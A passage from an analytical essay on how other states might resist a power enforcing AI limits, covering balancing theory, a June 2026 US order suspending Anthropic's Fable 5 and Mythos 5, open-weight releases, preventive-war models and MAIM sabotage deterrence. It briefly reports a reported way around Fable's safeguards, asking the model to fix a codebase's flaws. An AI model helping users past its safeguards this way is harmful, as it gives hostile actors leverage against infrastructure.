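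Neither the United States nor China would start with much trust. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in early 2025, a median of 37% of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, 27% trusted China and 53% trusted the European Union. The EU has ASML, a large market and much experience writing rules, but it has no army and few frontier models, and it could not stop either of the other two.

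## How other states push back

Governments that distrust an enforcer can withhold their help. They can also arm themselves, form alliances against it, or learn to do without the things it controls. Political scientists call this balancing and have argued for decades over when states do it.

### What makes a state balance

Hard balancing means gathering military strength, either by building up a state's own capabilities or by forming alliances. Defense Priorities' *Grand strategy* (2024) calls these internal and external balancing. Soft balancing uses economic, technological and diplomatic means to make the dominant state's policies slower and more expensive, without threatening war. Against a state enforcing AI limits, hard balancing might mean air defences around a data centre, or a pact to defend it. Soft balancing might mean customs officers deliberately overlooking smuggled chips, votes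 against the enforcer in an inspectorate, or subsidies for a domestic chip industry.

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argued that states balance against the most threatening state, whereas traditional theory held that they balance against the strongest. He drew mainly on alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. In his account, threat depends on total power, proximity, offensive capability and how aggressive a state's intentions seem. This would explain why most rich countries sided with the United States in the Cold War against the weaker Soviet Union, whose armies were much closer to them.

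Enforcing AI limits could make a state more threatening on all four counts. Its power would grow every year if it exempted itself and kept building better models while other states were held to the limits. Proximity would matter less, because a state that acts through chip sales and cloud accounts can reach Jakarta as easily as Toronto. A country's exposure would depend on how much it relied on the enforcer's suppliers, so close allies might be the most exposed.

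Offensive capability would rise because most of the tools for stopping a hidden training run are also weapons. An agency that can break into a secret laboratory's network can probably break into a power company's, and other governments can't tell from the tools which one it plans to break into.

The enforcer has the most control over how others see its intentions. It could reassure other states by obeying its own limits, opening its data centres to inspection and refusing to trade enforcement for money. But its intentions can change after one election, while the cyber weapons and the chip register would remain, so a cautious government might balance against an enforcer that it currently trusts.

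### Whether states balance against a lone superpower

No great coalition formed against the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth argued that none would, because the American lead in wealth, weapons and technology was too large for any likely coalition to match. He added that a country that armed itself to try would frighten its neighbours long before it worried the United States, and those neighbours could turn to the Americans for help.

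In *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005), Robert Pape argued that other powers had tolerated American dominance because they thought it benign, and that the Bush administration's readiness for preventive war was destroying that belief. He saw soft balancing in Turkey's refusal to let American troops invade Iraq from its soil and in French, German and Russian resistance to the war at the UN. He thought that if states got used to coordinating like this, they might later turn to hard balancing. T. V. Paul, in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005), explained that they had not yet done so because American behaviour, though it worried them, didn't threaten their sovereignty, and because they still depended on the trade and security that the United States provided.

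Other scholars thought that what Pape and Paul called soft balancing was ordinary politics. In *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (2005), Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth examined the best-known cases, including Russian help for Iran's nuclear programme and European defence cooperation. They found that economic interests, regional worries, policy disagreements and domestic politics explained these cases better than a wish to check American power. Russia's nuclear industry, for example, needed customers. In *Waiting for Balancing* (2005), Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander pointed out that the other major powers had neither raised military spending much nor formed an alliance. They thought soft balancing looked like the diplomatic friction that had always existed, even between allies. They also thought most governments had little to fear from Washington, because it was pursuing terrorists and a few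 hostile regimes.

A state policing AI would have many more targets. It would want to inspect every country with a large data centre and, under rules like MIRI's, to know what their scientists were studying. That undermines Lieber and Alexander's reason for expecting little resistance, and it makes the enforcer more like the threat to sovereignty that Paul thought was missing. Wohlforth's argument about the size of the American lead still applies to Brazil or Japan, but much less to China, the only other country with a large share of the world's compute.

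The longest historical record favours those who doubt that states will balance against a dominant power. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) compared the great powers of Europe with the wider maritime world over the past five centuries, examining how the concentration of power in each system was related to the number and size of coalitions for or against the leader. States often balanced against a potential hegemon in Europe but did so much less at sea, where opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller as power became more concentrated. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. An earlier paper by Levy and Thompson, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), reported that even in Europe the great powers reliably balanced only against a land power approaching hegemony.

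Levy and Thompson explain this pattern by arguing that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. A state enforcing AI limits would resemble a sea power in that it would act from a distance and mostly through trade. But it would also send inspectors into other countries' laboratories and close some of them. If states balance against intrusion from any source, the history of sea powers understates the resistance an enforcer would face. The pattern also rests on few independent cases, because only a handful of states led at sea in those centuries.

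### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5, which lacked some of the safeguards, was mostly for vetted organisations, DW reported. Three days later the government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national. Fortune (2026) confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its older models online. The United States had previously applied export controls to AI chips but never to an AI model, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026).

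The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said a demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic has an interest in reassuring its hundreds of millions of users, and the government has not published its own evidence. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the order, accept that a model this capable could give a hostile actor real advantages against banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

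Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when the US government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5. On the same day OpenAI said it had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as part of a wider American effort to review new models before release. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change". Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, after nearly three weeks in which foreign users, such as a German bank or an Indian hospital, could only wait.

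### The releases that followed

On 13 June the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, began offering its new model GLM-5.2 to subscribers. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) reports that Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, announced the model under the slogan "Frontier Intelligence Belongs to Everyone". Three days later Z.ai published the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify them, and SemiAnalysis quotes its promise of "no regional limits, technical access without borders". On 14 June the city government of Rio de Janeiro also published an open model. Later that month the Japanese company Sakana AI launched Fugu Ultra, which the company's *Sakana Fugu* advertised as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

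Graylin and Rosenwasser say that all three announcements were responses to the order. Brooks and Wohlforth's objection to the soft-balancing theory suggests checking this by asking whether Z.ai, Rio and Sakana would have done the same without the order.

Z.ai would certainly have had a model to release even without the order. The order reached Anthropic early on 13 June, Beijing time, which left Z.ai less than a day to react, and a model of this size takes far longer to train. The order could have changed only the launch date and the slogan. It may well have changed both, because Z.ai launched on a Saturday, without benchmark results or downloadable weights. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* calls the weekend launch unusual and opportunistic, but suggests that Z.ai was exploiting a different grievance, the hidden safeguards that Anthropic had placed on AI researchers.

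Rio's project was also under way long before June. The city had released an earlier open model in January 2026, according to PromptLayer's *Rio-3.0-Open*. The page for the new model, prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, does not mention the order. On that page, the city apologizes for having uploaded the wrong version of the model, a mistake that might reflect haste or just a small team.

Sakana mentioned the order openly, but it had opened a beta test of Fugu in April that already included an "Ultra" model. In its beta announcement, Sakana talked about performance and convenience but not export controls, though export controls were in the headline by June.

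The order therefore gave two companies a better sales pitch and may have brought forward a launch date, but it didn't create the models. None of the three releases came from a national government, and a wish for customers or prestige is enough to explain them, as Brooks and Wohlforth would have expected. These commercial motives are little help to an enforcer, because a company that sells independence from Washington for profit weakens American choke points as much as one that does it on principle.

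The order may have had more effect on buyers. GLM-5.2 rose to the top of the rankings of openly available models within a week, according to Tom's Hardware (*Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*). It might have done so on quality alone. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. An order less than three weeks old can't explain much of that. Chatham House, a British institute, had already found that governments were seeking more self-reliance in AI in 2025 and early 2026 because they increasingly saw dependence on foreign suppliers as a danger. The order confirmed a fear that many of them already had, but nobody has measured how much it increased that fear.

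### Ways out and what they still depend on

The easiest way for a state to escape an enforcer's choke points is to download an open-weight model and run it on domestic computers. Willison (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest text-only open-weight model when it came out. Interconnects compares it with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 204 days earlier, and estimates that Chinese open models usually trail closed American ones by six to nine months.

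That gap still matters for demanding work. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* describes a test of business documents in which GLM-5.2 scored 1,266 on a chess-style rating scale, against 1,356 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,587 for Fable 5. On the usual version of that scale, a judge would prefer Fable 5's work to GLM-5.2's about 86% of the time. A foreign company that lost Fable 5 could have switched to GLM-5.2, but it would have done slightly better with Opus 4.8, another American model, which Anthropic had not withdrawn.

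Users of open-weight models also depend on someone to publish the next one. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) expect security agencies in the leading countries to press for an end to open releases once the models become dangerous enough. According to Park (2026), in *Zhipu Doubles Down on Open Access as Beijing Considers Closing the Door*, Beijing was considering something similar by the summer of 2026.

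Making chips at home gives a country more lasting independence, but only China has made much progress so far. Z.ai purportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. If that is true, American chip controls constrain Chinese developers less than the gap in chip quality suggests. After Washington approved sales of NVIDIA's H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, although it was better than any domestic chip they could get. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that building the most capable models isn't China's overriding priority. The decision would also make sense if Beijing expects Washington to cut off supplies again and is willing to fall behind for a while to prepare.

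Most national AI programmes are less independent than they appear. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think are both built on Alibaba's Qwen. Rio blended Qwen with another open model, Nex-N2-Pro, then trained the result to imitate a stronger model. These governments have reduced their dependence on American companies by relying on a Chinese one. They still benefit, because Alibaba can't disable the model they already have, though it can refuse to publish its next one.

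Sakana has a different kind of independence. Its Fugu is a fairly small model that divides a task among other developers' models and combines their answers, so it can drop a supplier that becomes unavailable. When Fugu launched in June, its pool didn't include Fable and Mythos because they weren't publicly accessible, and it apparently relied on other American models instead. Fugu could cope with an order against one American laboratory, but an order against all of them would leave it much weaker. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) explains that by September the company had added many more open-weight models, including some from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's models are also American, but Washington can't recall copies that Sakana has already downloaded.

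The most ambitious plan for avoiding dependence on a dominant power is a joint laboratory for what Abecassis and colleagues call "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies with real but scattered strengths in AI. The blueprint appeared in November 2025, seven months before the order, and its signatories, about thirty in all, include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They think that if such a country adopts American or Chinese AI, the supplier can copy its data, withhold the best models or dictate the terms of trade, and that if it refuses, its economy and defences will fall behind. No mid-sized country can afford to keep up alone, but several could split the cost of training, which is the largest cost of a frontier model and stays the same however many countries share the result.

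The bridge powers would start with far less compute than the United States or China. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had compute equal to about 79,000 H100s, against 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. But Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion by 2028, about as much as the EU had committed to its whole programme. They put more hope in methods that need less compute and in people, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

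Their plan wouldn't end dependence on American hardware. It deliberately focuses on models and leaves other dependencies for later, so the partnership would presumably keep buying American chips, which Washington could refuse to sell. The partners would have some leverage because ASML's chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands, but withholding them would also hurt the partners' own chip supply.

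### How coercion can spread the technology

An enforcer uses the same suppliers to monitor other countries and to coerce them. A country that replaces those suppliers so that nobody can cut it off also stops appearing in their records, whether or not it has anything to hide.

| Way out | Threat it removes | What the country still needs | What inspectors lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Closed accounts | New releases, mostly Chinese | Records of who uses the model, and for what |
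| Home-made chips | A chip embargo | Foreign chip-making machines, for now | Sales records showing where the chips are |
| National model based on Qwen | Loss of American models | Alibaba's next release; imported chips | Usage records, though imported chips remain traceable |
| Joint laboratory | Loss of American and Chinese models | American chip designs | Little, if the members accept inspection |

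The loss is hard to reverse. Suppose losing access to American AI would cost a country 50, and an independent supply would cost 10 a year, with 7 for building it and 3 for running it. The country will build its own supply once it thinks the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 20%. An order like the one in June might raise its estimate from 5% to 25%. If the enforcer then behaves well and the estimate falls to 10%, the country will still keep its own supply, because it has already paid to build it and spending 3 a year to run it makes sense at any risk above 6%.

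Something similar happened with payments. In 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, Western politicians talked of disconnecting Russia from SWIFT, and Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks. Russia responded by building its own messaging system and card network. When the West disconnected major Russian banks in 2022 and the card companies left, cards kept working inside the country. The threat had lost much of its force before anyone carried it out in full, though payments abroad remained difficult. Messages on the Russian system also don't appear in the SWIFT records that the US Treasury uses.

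States trying to escape a dominant power's control can turn to the kind of AI models that the limits are supposed to stop. GLM-5.2, for example, uses about 40 billion of its weights at a time. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each word fragment, its training would have passed MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP after about 4.2 trillion fragments, and developers generally train models this large on several times that many. A government that frightens its allies into using such models increases demand for training runs that the limits would ban.

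Inspectors would also find the copies hard to trace. The full file is 1.51 terabytes, slightly too large for the memory of sixteen H100s, the biggest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored. Stored at half the numerical precision, it would fit on about ten H100s. Anyone with the GLM-5.2 weights can also try to improve the model through post-training, usually with much less hardware than the original training needed. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and according to SemiAnalysis it used the same base model and got all its improvement from post-training.

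The Lowy Institute wants countries such as Australia to pursue "power dilution", so that many of them hold a stake in AI and none can dominate. That is a sensible defence against a hegemon, but if dilution means more frontier laboratories, inspectors would have more sites to check and a treaty would need the agreement of more governments. A joint European and Asian laboratory could be independent and still register its chips and admit inspectors, and its members might accept limits more readily if they had helped to write them. They are least likely to cooperate if they built the laboratory to escape the dominant power that employs the inspectors.

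### Why weak states may side with the enforcer

Many governments will probably do none of this. Walt himself thought that weak states were more likely than strong ones to side with a threatening power, which political scientists call bandwagoning. A small country adds little to an opposing coalition but can suffer badly for joining it, especially if no strong ally is available. Levy and Thompson also found more alliances with the leading sea power than against it.

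Recent American chip policy fits this view. When Washington replaced its public export rule with private bargaining in 2025, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and South Korea negotiated for chips, and none of them organised an opposing bloc. The Emirates also show that a country can seek American chips and still use Chinese models, since developers there built K2-Think on one. A country that hedges like this may cooperate with an enforcer for years and still be ready to stop.

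An enforcer that wants lasting cooperation could make its supply harder to interrupt. In the example above, ninety days' notice, a right of appeal and a backup model in the country's own inspected data centre might reduce the harm from losing access from 50 to 20. The country would then build its own supply only if it put the yearly risk of a cut-off above 50%, up from 20%. The enforcer could also provide the supervised compute that MIRI proposes, or share the wealth that AI produces, which the Lowy Institute wants a global treaty to guarantee. A vote on who faces punishment would give weaker states some protection against the enforcer as well as against its targets.

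All these offers reduce the enforcer's power to threaten. Lutnick's letter kept that power, since it restored access but reserved the right to withdraw it again. A government that also wants to use its choke points in trade disputes will be reluctant to promise more than that. China would gain the least from such promises, because it has its own models and is building its own chips. As China relies less on American suppliers, Washington will have fewer ways short of force to enforce AI limits against it.

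## How enforcement can lead to preventive war

When embargoes and closed accounts no longer work against a state that breaks AI limits, the enforcer has to give up or use force. MIRI's draft treaty allows cyber and military attacks as a last resort, and most such attacks would be preventive. A state fights a preventive war to stop a future shift in power, and a pre-emptive war to get ahead of an attack it thinks is imminent. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, was a preventive war against weapons that turned out not to exist. Karl Mueller of the RAND research institute notes in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that pre-emption may be legal but prevention usually isn't.

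### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that could foresee its result would both gain by agreeing to that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes can't reach such an agreement. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later be able and tempted to break it. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell traced several kinds of war to this problem and stressed that a shift in power between the two sides has to be large and fast to cause war in this way.

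Suppose a declining state, D, and a rising state, R, divide something worth 1 each year. D would win a war fought this year with probability p1, and a war fought in any later year with probability p2. The winner keeps everything from then on, and the war reduces the payoffs of D and R by cD and cR a year. Both states give this year a weight of 1 − δ and the future a weight of δ, where δ is between 0 and 1.

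If D attacks now, it can expect p1 − cD a year. If it waits, the most that R can give it this year is the whole prize, which contributes 1 − δ. From next year R could expect 1 − p2 − cR from a war, so it won't accept less than that in a deal, and D can count on at most p2 + cR. D therefore attacks if

p1 − cD > (1 − δ) + δ(p2 + cR)

Let p1 be 0.8, p2 be 0.2, both costs 0.1 and δ 0.9. Attacking is worth 0.70 to D and waiting is worth at most 0.37, so D attacks. Both states would do better if R gave D 0.75 every year, because D would get more than 0.70 and R would keep 0.25, which is more than the 0.10 it could expect from a war now. But D knows that next year R could expect 0.70 from a war and would have no reason to settle for 0.25.

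D would also keep the peace if its power declined less. If p2 is 0.6, waiting is worth up to 0.73, slightly more than attacking. A higher cost of war would have the same effect. If cD is 0.5, attacking is worth only 0.30, so D prefers the 0.37 from waiting. When both sides care almost entirely about the future, D attacks if the shift in power, p1 − p2, is larger than approximately the combined cost of the war, cD + cR.

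### Which side would attack

The declining state could be the enforcer. Suppose the United States is holding another country to a cap on training, and that country's engineers find a much cheaper way to train models. Washington can still coerce the country this year, but perhaps not once the country finishes a system trained with the new method. The country could promise never to use the system against American interests, but Washington could not enforce that promise.

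The declining state could also be a rival that expects the enforcer to exempt itself from the limits and become too strong to attack. Suppose this rival has a 40% chance of winning a war today and will have a 5% chance once the enforcer has superintelligence, with the other numbers as before. Attacking is worth 0.30 and waiting is worth at most 0.235, so the rival attacks even though it will probably lose. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state whose strategic desperation led it into a disastrous war.

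An equal freeze that both sides can verify removes this motive. If p2 equals p1, the condition for war can't hold, whatever the other numbers are. This is the best security argument for AI limits, but it applies only to limits that bind the enforcer too.

In the model, the shift in power happens without anyone choosing it, but a government has to decide to start a forbidden training run. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro made this point about weapons programmes in *Known Unknowns* (2014). If other states can see a programme starting, and a war to stop it would harm them less than letting it succeed, their threat of war is believable and the government has no reason to start. On this view, uncertainty causes wars, because a government may gamble that nobody will notice its programme, or a nervous rival may attack one that doesn't exist. Good inspections would therefore prevent wars as well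 as violations, but inspectors will find it harder to tell what an AI laboratory is doing than what an enrichment plant is doing.

### RAND's study of preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked how strongly this logic applies to AGI. Four variables matter in their framework:

- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
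- how well the available forms of attack would work
- how much those attacks would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is coming anyway, either as a war or as extortion once the rival is stronger

An analysis of three scenarios in which the pressure to attack might turn into war concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms. It also concluded that a state would be more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

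This may be because a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast about a system that might never work. A state that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose, and its AI may have given it better weapons and cyber tools, which would raise p1 and lower cD. An enforcer that keeps frontier AI for itself while stopping everyone else from developing it is in this position, and its attack would also count as law enforcement under a treaty.

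The danger depends heavily on what leaders believe. According to a later version of the study, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, the odds of an attack are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, countries that fall behind will feel they have time to catch up.

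Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks people who advise governments face a dilemma, because explaining how powerful AI might become seems like a duty but could make leaders more willing to attack. Campaigners for AI limits can hardly avoid this dilemma, since no government will sign a treaty like MIRI's unless it takes superintelligence very seriously. If that government then can't get the treaty, or thinks a rival is cheating on it, it already holds the beliefs that make an attack most likely.

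So far, few leaders seem to hold the beliefs that would lead them to start a preventive war over AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers may keep dismissing superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Even then, the United States and China would find it hard to justify attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looked harmless. They might still attack if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, much as Washington accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. The paper also warns that a crisis over Taiwan could start for the usual reasons but turn into a war more easily because both sides wanted the chip factories.

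### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of sabotage to create stability. Their "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because neither would survive the retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none should make the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought sabotage was easy enough that MAIM already described the position of the AI powers.

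*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American AI policy institute IAPS, reduces the deterrence argument to three claims: China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, that expectation will lead it to sabotage the American project or threaten to, and the United States will back down in response instead of risking a world war. The argument needs all three to be true. If each had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the argument would have only about a one-in-three chance of holding.

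Many critics of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) doubt that states could see each other's progress well enough to know when to act. Cold War governments could count missile silos from space, but a laboratory might make its decisive advance through a better training method that uses no extra electricity. A rival could miss that advance, or mistake an ordinary upgrade for it. MAIM also requires a state to act first and on a guess, whereas a state with a secure nuclear arsenal can wait until it is attacked before retaliating. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM a "hyperactive" form of mutual assured destruction, with a constant danger of pre-emptive attack, and prefers mutual restraint and more resilient AI systems.

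Sabotage could also escalate. Mueller thinks large wars between great powers will remain the easiest to deter, because the harm they would do is obvious. A limited attack looks less harmful and safer for the attacker, especially if the attacker expects nobody to trace it, but a small war can grow into a large one. The threat of retaliatory sabotage would not deter every state either. A state that was losing the race might willingly accept damage to its own AI industry if it could also damage the leader's.

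AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies to critics that the tension comes from building superintelligence, which other states might regard as an act of war, and would exist even if no one had proposed MAIM. It argues that the right stabilising measures could turn the resulting impulse towards sabotage into a system of deterrence. The first point is convincing, because the commitment problem gives states a motive for sabotage whether or not anyone has a theory of it. The reply is weaker on visibility, because states can agree on a red line and still be unable to see who has crossed it.

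AI limits might make violations easier to identify, since "more than 10^24 FLOP" is much clearer than "an aggressive bid for dominance" and inspectors can count chips. But Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) also depends on every power being able to disable every other power's project. If a single enforcer can disable everyone else's data centres and protect its own, the threat of sabotage no longer restrains it.

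### RAND's games

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the race between the United States and China as a series of games for RAND. In the simplest game, both countries grow fastest if they cooperate, but sabotage is each country's better choice whatever the other does, so both choose it. Repeating the game, adding the prospect of "wonder weapons" or allowing pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Root found conditions for cooperation only after adding dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that nobody can control.

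An example with invented payoffs shows why a common danger helps countries cooperate. Suppose each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Each country then does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Now suppose that the race continues unless both hold back, and that a continuing race lowers each country's payoff by 2 because of the risk of catastrophe. A country that trusts the other to hold back will now do the same, since it gets 3 that way and only 2 by sabotaging. But if it expects sabotage, it still does better by sabotaging too, which gets it 0 instead of −1.

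That trust requires more than private worry, because a government that fears uncontrolled AI gains nothing by holding back if its rival doesn't share the fear. In a separate RAND model, countries likewise keep accelerating until they can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks. The results of such games depend on the payoffs the modeller chooses, and nobody knows the real ones. Still, they suggest that a treaty's inspections and public evidence may matter more than its penalties.

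### Whether nuclear weapons still deter

In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, written thirty years after his original paper, Fearon argues that advanced AI will probably not free any country from the fear of nuclear retaliation. To do so, it would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, since nobody can rehearse such an attack on a real enemy. Fearon thinks even a superintelligent planner couldn't reliably estimate the chance of success, and the defender could make the problem harder with decoys. He finds a perfect defence even less plausible, partly because a missile isn't the only way to deliver a bomb.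 Russia has already responded to American missile defences by developing a nuclear-powered torpedo.

Fearon uses North Korea to show what nuclear weapons can do for a weak state. It has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet no American government could safely invade it. He compares conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one.

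If Fearon is right, both sides of the inequality change. Attacking a nuclear power would still do the attacker ruinous harm, so cD is high. Falling behind in AI is also less dangerous for a nuclear power, because it can still defend its vital interests, so p2 doesn't fall sharply. China and the United States would each have little reason to attack the other's AI laboratories.

The argument applies only to the nine states with nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could make armies much better at taking territory from everyone else. An enforcer could therefore bomb a data centre in Malaysia at a tolerable risk, but not one in China. Non-nuclear governments that noticed this difference would have a new reason to want nuclear weapons.

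Fearon also leaves aside the danger that worries MIRI most, saying that he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone has little to lose by attacking, so the threat of nuclear retaliation would do much less to deter it. Fearon does argue that if people may imagine any power for AI that the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. He offers this as a reason to be sceptical of such speculation, but a government that takes the speculation seriously could decide to follow that policy.

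Mueller's chapter in the same volume identifies the main weakness in Fearon's reassurance. Leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a country could attack to stop a rival from acquiring a power that AI will never provide. Fearon himself doubts that a leader would calmly plan a first strike, but he worries about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. Neither government would then have time to find out what the other's AI could really do.

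The United States could also wrongly expect China to attack. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may not want to attack American AI projects. They might prefer to let the Americans build AGI first, then copy it and put it to use faster. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. In that case, if the United States struck China to forestall an attack, it would cause the war it was trying to avoid.

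### Attacks on nuclear programmes

No state has attacked another to stop it from building AI, but several have attacked nuclear programmes. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examined cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country that had no nuclear weapons. It found that this was more likely if the two countries had fought before, if their foreign policies diverged, and if the target was highly autocratic. These findings suggest that states attack the programmes of enemies and tolerate those of friends. An AI enforcer that behaved the same way would apply its limits unevenly.

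Great powers have considered attacking one another's nuclear programmes. American officials discussed striking China's before its first test in 1964, and the Soviet Union raised the idea with Washington in 1969, but neither country attacked. These cases are closer precedents for AI than the raids on smaller countries, because the main suspects in AI are also great powers.

Israel carried out the most famous of those raids on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) challenges the common view that the raid was a success, which rests on the fact that Iraq never made a bomb with the reactor. She found that Iraq's nuclear effort had been drifting before the raid and that its leaders had not committed to building a weapon. Afterwards Saddam Hussein backed a secret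 programme that didn't depend on a large, visible reactor. Dan Reiter estimated in 2005 that the programme grew from about 400 scientists to 7,000. The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended it.

Nobody can know what Iraq would have done with a working reactor, so the raid may have delayed its nuclear program as well as strengthening Saddam's resolve. A bombed country also doesn't always try again. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it, although civil war broke out there four years later.

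Iran is the most recent case. On 13 June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed several Iranian scientists and commanders. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days later. The day before the attack, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, though the agency's head said he had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Iran accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, bombing three nuclear sites, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

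President Trump said that the strikes had obliterated their targets, but in early July the Pentagon estimated that they had delayed Iran's programme by one to two years. Before the war Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, and inspectors could no longer account for that uranium. The strikes had damaged the plants, but they had also left other governments knowing much less about what Iran was doing.

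The ceasefire didn't settle the dispute over uranium that had started the war. At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and in March Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

In the commitment model a single war decides everything for good, but the bombing of Iran led to a second war within nine months. A raid that only delays a rival is worth less than p1 − cD, because the attacker must expect to repeat it or accept the shift in power later. The length of the delay from a raid on an AI project would depend on the target. Bombs destroy chips, but the surviving researchers would still know how to train the model and might have a copy elsewhere. A country that makes its own chips could rebuild, while one that imports them might wait much longer because the enforcer could refuse to sell it replacements.

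The Iraqi precedent also suggests that a bombed laboratory might scatter its chips among small sites and put its best people to work on methods that need less compute, rather than build another large cluster. Both are much harder for inspectors to detect than a large training run.

### Making an attack less tempting

Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack into three strategies. A state can protect its AI projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or reassure its rivals so that they see less need to attack. These strategies can conflict. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favour leaving data centres open to attack, because a rival that can still stop a project has less reason to panic. A state that shields its projects gives up that reassurance. Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for it, although he concedes that companies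 seeking investment will exaggerate anyway.

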